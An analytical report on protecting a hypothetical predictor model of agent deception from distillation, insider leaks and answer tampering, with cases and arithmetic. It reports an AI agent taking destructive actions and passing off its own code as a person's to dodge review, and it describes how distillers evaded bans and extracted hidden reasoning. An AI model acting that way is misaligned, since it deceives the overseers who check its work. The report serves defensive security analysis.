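These are the companies' own accounts of their rivals' behaviour, and outsiders can't check most of them. American security agencies made similar accusations in September, but they also have an interest in the contest with China. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the copiers' gain "substantial" in February but said the company couldn't quantify it precisely (Fox News, *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

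No single account needs to do much. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. OpenAI's 4,000 users sent about four suspicious requests each, so a limit of 100 questions a day would have stopped at most the busiest of them. Each prompt also looked harmless on its own. Anthropic gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which many customers might write. The campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

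#### How the companies responded

Both companies closed accounts, but this had limited effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It also asks some users to prove their identity and has built classifiers to detect distillation attempts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week.

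In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. This is a problem for a predictor's operator, who would want to make access easiest for universities and small safety groups.

The companies also made each answer less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports the company's own tests of automated attacks that try to recover hidden reasoning from earlier prompts. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the updated safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained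 on summaries.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. A predictor's operator should reject this, as it should any secretly weakened answer, because honest users could not tell if their answers had been altered.

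#### Whether a predictor would be as easy to copy

A predictor would probably be harder to copy than a chatbot. Anyone collecting its answers to train a copy would have much less traffic in which to hide their queries. If all users together may ask 1,000 questions a day, 16 million exchanges would take about 44 years. And if most users receive only a probability, each answer would be of very little use for training. Explanations would help train a copy as a language model's reasoning does, which is another reason to give them to few people.

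But an agent builder may need only a rough substitute for the predictor, not a full copy. Engineers who work with slow computer simulations often train a fast, approximate substitute on a few thousand results, use it to discard bad ideas, and run the full simulation only on the promising ones. A substitute that ranks variants of D could be used the same way. After training it on 2,000 scores, the builder could rank 100,000 variants without querying the real predictor, then submit only the best twenty. Nobody knows how many answers a useful substitute would need. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation could bring large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

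Refusing dangerous questions might not keep dangerous knowledge out of the copy either. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help someone reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the conversations it was trained on contained little about those subjects, because it had picked up the original model's general reasoning ability. A copy trained only on a predictor's answers about deception might likewise learn something about which designs work well, since D's honesty and its incompetence have the same cause.

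Some copiers also choose the least protected model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because of the safeguards and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model. If a second operator ran a predictor with looser rules, the main effect of the first operator's strict rules would be to send builders to the second.

### Budgets, histories, delays and ageing

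An operator could turn the shared cap on questions about close variants of one design into a permanent budget. This would work well against copying, which needs many answers, but much less well against a search for the best variant, because the first answers bring most of the gain. Cutting the budget from 1,000 answers to 100 reduces the best variant's lead over the average only from 3.2 to 2.5 standard deviations. Either budget would also make the university researcher's study impossible, since it needs 2,000 answers.

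Shared budgets can also run out before an important question comes up. If an agent company uses up the budget for D in March, nobody can investigate a new worry about D in April. A user who is refused because others have used up the budget also learns that somebody else is interested in designs like D. The operator could reserve part of every budget for vetted safety researchers, but it would again face the difficulty of identifying them.

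Another response is to judge each question together with the user's earlier questions. People can split a request that a language model would refuse into parts that each look harmless, and OpenAI has improved how well Astra's safeguards account for earlier conversations. This approach could work even if the predictor doesn't store past questions, because the screening software would keep the history.

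A user's query history may also show what they are trying to do. A researcher studying how memory affects honesty will probably choose variants in advance, spread evenly from little memory to a lot. An engineer searching for a high-scoring design will base the next variants on whichever scored best so far. Researchers sometimes follow up a surprising result in the same way, so this pattern would be a better reason to talk to the user than to close the account. The pattern also disappears if the engineer buys the answers from other people. The security agencies recommend comparing activity across providers for this reason, and a single operator would at least have all the records in one place.

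Delaying scores can help in a way that a daily limit doesn't, because it slows a step-by-step search much more than a planned study. If the operator releases scores only once a week, a researcher who planned all 2,000 questions beforehand can submit them together and wait one week. An engineer who wants ten rounds of improvement needs ten weeks, because each round depends on the scores from the last. Weekly release can't stop the engineer from submitting 1,000 variants in a single batch and keeping the best, and it would be a nuisance for a researcher who needs to know about D before training starts on Friday.

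The benefit of a longer delay depends on how quickly design knowledge loses value. The nearest available figure is the lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier, which Just Security, a law and policy website, puts at about seven months on average since 2023. That lag reflects differences in chips, money and staff as much as in knowledge, so it is weak evidence of how long one explanation stays useful. A seven-month delay would remove a little over half of an answer's value if that value halves every six months, but less than a fifth if it halves every two years.

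Ageing also limits how much a patient user can accumulate. Suppose someone receives a answers every month and each loses half its value every h months. The old answers fade as new ones arrive, and the total value levels off at

a / (1 − 2^(−1/h))

measured in fresh answers. At 100 answers a month and a half-life of six months, the collection never becomes worth more than about 917 fresh answers. With a half-life of two years, the ceiling is about 3,500. An operator who knew the half-life could choose a monthly allowance that keeps every user below a chosen ceiling.

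The formula, in which answers only lose value, does not account for conclusions drawn from many answers together, which may stay useful longer than any single answer. For example, an engineer who notices that better written notes helped nearly all of 1,000 variants of D has learned something about agents in general and can apply it to D's replacement.

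## Insiders and the operator's own use

An engineer outside the operator may need thousands of permitted answers to work out why design D fails, while someone who works for the operator might only have to open a file. No one is employed to run such a predictor yet, so the evidence about insiders comes by analogy from companies that guard chip designs and language models.

### Four kinds of insider

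Which of the controls on outside users stop working depends on the insider's job:

- Staff who can query without screening include the people who test the predictor and the reviewers who check flagged answers. Testers have to see what it would answer with the filters off, and reviewers read explanations that users don't get. Rate limits usually stop applying too, since one automated test can send thousands of questions in an hour. The query log still works if test questions go into it.
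- Staff who can reach the weights can get around all four controls at once, because a copy runs wherever its owner likes. Staff who can read the query log don't need to ask anything, so there is nothing to screen or count.
- Contractors and partners may have passed only their own employer's identity check. The operator knows the partner company but perhaps not the person at the keyboard. If the partner reaches the predictor through its own systems, the operator no longer fully controls the hosting either.
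- AI agents that query on behalf of staff use an employee's account. The identity check shows whose account it is, but the employee may never read the questions. A rate limit that suits a person who studies each answer also does little to restrain a hundred agents if each has its own allowance.

An agent of this kind has a goal, a memory and software tools. Connecting it to the predictor creates the query loop that Bengio and colleagues warn about, and an employee could connect the two just by asking the agent to take over some routine work.

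Agents may also not reliably follow internal rules. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. In one example, the model tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. An operator should therefore not let agents label their own questions as safety work.

### A theft at Google and a leak at Anthropic

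Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented insider theft at an AI company. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. During the same period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one company in China and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

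According to the 2024 indictment, Google detected Ding uploading more files to a second personal account in early December 2023, and an investigator questioned him about it around 8 December. Later that month, Google learned that Ding had appeared as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his past network activity, and seems to have found the earlier uploads only at that point. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

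A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding received one day less than a year, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

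Ding's case suggests that the law can deter a predictor's staff more than its users, because an employee who takes the operator's trade secrets commits a crime, while an engineer who builds a better agent from a permitted answer usually breaks no law. But Ding took thousands of pages over 11 months, which gave Google many chances to notice. An employee who only has to remember one sentence about D's memory would be harder to catch, because there would be no record of a file transfer.

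The other case involved a contractor. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking capabilities, only to selected partners. A small group on a private Discord channel gained unauthorized access the day it was announced, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for a third-party contractor to Anthropic, and that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

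The group gained use of the model, and none of these reports mentions stolen weights. With a predictor, use alone would be enough to get its answers. The access became public because a member of the group gave Bloomberg a live demonstration and screenshots, according to Developments Today's *Anthropic Reviews Reported Access to Restricted AI Model*. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the investigation.

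Google's checks caught a late upload, but the company uncovered the main theft only after it learned of Ding's appearance in Beijing. In the Mythos case, a member of the group told a journalist about the access. A company can't count on thieves to expose themselves in these ways, because a careful one would stay quiet.

Governments could also recruit insiders or steal the weights from outside. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that tried hard enough "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biology capabilities without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It added that it didn't believe such states were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Anthropic was still developing its protections. The judgement concerns biology, but anyone who stole the weights would also get the model's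 other capabilities. A predictor's operator would probably be smaller than Anthropic and have less to spend on security.

### The arithmetic of trust

Suppose n people have access to the explanation of why D fails, and each independently has a chance p of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 people and a 1% chance each, P is about 87%. The 1% is an assumption, and AI companies don't publish figures that could replace it. For P to fall to 10% with the same 200 people, each person's chance of leaking would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 1,900.

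The formula assumes that people leak for unrelated reasons, but a pay cut, a new owner or a dispute about safety can give many employees the same motive at once. Suppose each person has a 0.2% chance of leaking in nine years out of ten, and an 8.2% chance in the tenth, after such an event. The average is still 1%, so the operator should still expect two leaks a year. But the leaks now cluster in the bad year, which would have about 16, so the chance of at least one leak in a randomly chosen year falls to 40%.

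Having leaks concentrated in one year instead of spread over every year is an improvement if the secret fits in one sentence, because the first leak does most of the harm. If each employee knows a different secret, 16 leaks in one year could be worse than two leaks in every year.

Detection helps partly by deterring leaks. If employees expect the operator to catch leakers, and this reduces each person's chance of leaking to 0.25%, P falls to 39%.

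| People with access | Each person's chance of leaking | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1%, independent | 87% |
| 200 | 1% on average, with shared motives | 40% |
| 200 | 0.25%, because they expect to be caught | 39% |
| 20 | 1%, independent | 18% |

Detection can also interrupt a long theft. If an employee takes 11 months to copy everything, as Ding did, and the operator has a 20% chance of noticing each month, the employee finishes undetected about 9% of the time. Detection helps much less when someone tells a friend why D fails, because the friend already knows by the time the operator finds out.

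### What internal controls cost

The easiest way to lower P is to let fewer people see the explanations. Hurel and colleagues base their recommendations for outside evaluators on principles such as need-to-know, least privilege (giving people only the permissions their task requires) and time-bound access. Two of the dangers they list, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose, also apply to an operator's own staff. On the day a tester moves to the accounts department, they should lose the right to switch off screening.

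Need-to-know limits would be practical for a small predictor. In the earlier example, human review of flagged questions took about 31 hours for every 1,000 queries, so four full-time reviewers could handle 1,000 queries a day. But these limits also leave fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. If only four people see the predictor's explanation for giving D a 4% chance of deceiving its overseers, the researchers best able to recognise a bad explanation may never read it.

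Two-person authorisation requires a second employee to approve a dangerous step, such as copying the weights, exporting the log or turning off the filters. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it requires this for access to its model weights. The rule works best if the employee can't choose the second person. If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of being willing to leak in a given year, there is about a 60% chance that at least two are willing in the same year, and they may find each other. If software picks the second person at random, and everyone willing to leak tries once, the chance that any attempt succeeds is about 2%.

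Shared motives weaken this protection. With the same bad year as before, the chance of a successful attempt rises from 2% to about 7.5%, because the second person is most likely to agree when the first is most likely to ask. People also approve things as a favour, as the colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have done without knowing about any theft.

Requiring two people for every question would double the staff time, so the operator would have to reserve it for rare steps. The requirement also can't stop someone who was entitled to read the explanation from leaking it later.

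Tamper-evident logs deal with insiders who try to cover their tracks. Each entry gets a hash, a short code computed from its text, and practically any change to the text changes the code. The calculation also includes the code of the entry before:

hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))

If an employee alters entry 17, its code changes, and so does every later code. The employee could recalculate them all, but if the operator sends the newest code to an outside body every evening, the recalculated codes won't match the one already sent. The operator can still delete old questions on schedule and keep only the codes.

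Such a log costs little to run, but it protects only the entries already made in it. It misses any queries a tester makes to a copy of the predictor on an unlogged machine. Somebody also has to read the log, and Google's difficulty with Ding was apparently that nobody examined the right records in time.

Outside auditors could do some of that reading. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, verify safety practices and report incidents. An operator could use such evaluators to check whether its staff obey the access rules, but they would also be insiders who could leak. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, adding ten auditors to 20 employees raises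 the chance of a leak from 18% to 26%, unless the auditors' presence makes everyone more careful.

An operator deciding how much to spend on security could start from the five security levels that RAND, an American think tank, published for AI model weights in 2024. The levels rank protection by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs at the first level, to criminal gangs and insiders at the third, to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. RAND expected the highest levels to take years of further investment.

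These levels are better suited to protecting the predictor's weights than its answers. A company can slow the theft of weights by limiting how much data may leave its network, but even if an operator reached the fifth level, an insider could still reveal the predictor's most useful explanation in conversation.

### Proving which model gave an answer

An insider could also change an answer instead of leaking it. If the predictor gives D a 30% chance of deceiving its overseers and an employee who wants D built changes that figure to 4%, the university researcher has no way to notice.

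Anthropic released a prototype in November 2026 that could expose such changes. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). It works in four steps:

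1. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights that doesn't reveal them.
2. A user asks a question, and the model answers.
3. The provider generates a proof that the committed model gave this answer to this question.
4. The user, or anyone else who has the fingerprint, the question and the answer, checks the proof on an ordinary processor. If another model produced the text or somebody altered it, the check fails.

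The fingerprint stays the same as long as the weights do, so a researcher who sees the forecast for D rise from 4% to 9% could confirm that the operator hadn't replaced the predictor in the meantime.

The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Generating proofs took roughly 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to generate proofs for 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from the same model.

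That overhead would be too high for a chatbot with millions of users, but probably not for a predictor. The table applies Help Net Security's figures to a predictor the size of Maverick that receives 1,000 questions a day, each 1,024 tokens long.

| Task | Measured in the test | At 1,000 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Generating proofs | 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor | About 2.6 hours on that processor |
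| Storing proofs | 18.78 MB each | About 19 GB |
| Checking proofs | 17 seconds each on 24 processor threads | About 4.7 hours |
| Preparing the model | 39 minutes for 16 million requests | Once every 44 years |

The technical limits are a bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and a detailed specification of D would probably be longer. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. It also requires whole-number arithmetic and no random choice of words, and most providers run models differently. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that of 192 replies generated in the conventional way, none matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone cheated. A predictor that always gives the same probability for the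 same question might adapt to these requirements more easily than a chatbot.

The proof also arrives after the answer. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that a user may already have read an altered reply by the time the check fails. For most predictor questions, the operator could wait for the proof before releasing the answer, since few researchers need a forecast within seconds.

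FlashProve's main value for a predictor would be to let an outside auditor confirm that the approved model gave the answers in the log. It doesn't keep answers secret, establish that they are true, or reveal questions that an insider asked without requesting a proof. The prototype isn't ready for this use, and Ticong notes that its developers don't maintain it and haven't announced plans to use it in Claude.

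### When the operator builds agents itself

All these remedies assume that insiders who use the predictor to improve agents are breaking the operator's rules. If the operator builds agents itself, they may be doing their jobs. A rule that restricts access by employer would bar the same engineers if they worked anywhere else. Howard's objection to Anthropic, that it restricts others while using its best model for its own frontier research, would then apply in full.

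Anthropic's figures from September 2026 indicate how many questions a company's internal systems could send to a predictor, though Anthropic doesn't run one. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

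If each of those agents asked a predictor one question a day, the company would receive 30,000 answers a day, compared with a total of 1,000 for all outside users under the cap discussed earlier. The company's agents would need 16 hours to get the 20,000 answers that would take an outside builder 200 days under a pooled limit. They also wouldn't face the delays meant to slow a step-by-step search for better designs, because the operator imposes those only on its customers.

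Anthropic monitors its agents closely. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 out of a billion. A second system reviews completed work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. If an engineer told an agent to ask the predictor how to make D succeed at month-long tasks, the request would be authorised work, and there would be no reason for a monitor of this kind to stop it.

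Most of the answers would probably serve capability work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. A predictor would produce a lot of such work, since the explanation of D's 4% helps both.

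The operator could bar its own engineers from querying the predictor, but that would defeat one of the best reasons for building it. Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to examine agents while companies are still training them. A company that learns D would deceive its overseers can stop before building it. To keep that benefit, a walled-off safety team, like the one suggested for the company researcher, could query the predictor and tell the engineers only whether to go ahead.

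A less drastic rule would treat the operator's agent teams as outside applicants. They would submit questions through the same screening, share one daily allowance with all their AI agents, and wait as long as everyone else. The operator would lose a commercial advantage, which may be why a company would pay to train a predictor in the first place. It would also be enforcing the rule against itself, so embedded evaluators would need a tamper-evident log of both internal and customer queries. They could then publish the share of the predictor's answers that went to the operator's own agent teams, which outsiders could not otherwise learn.
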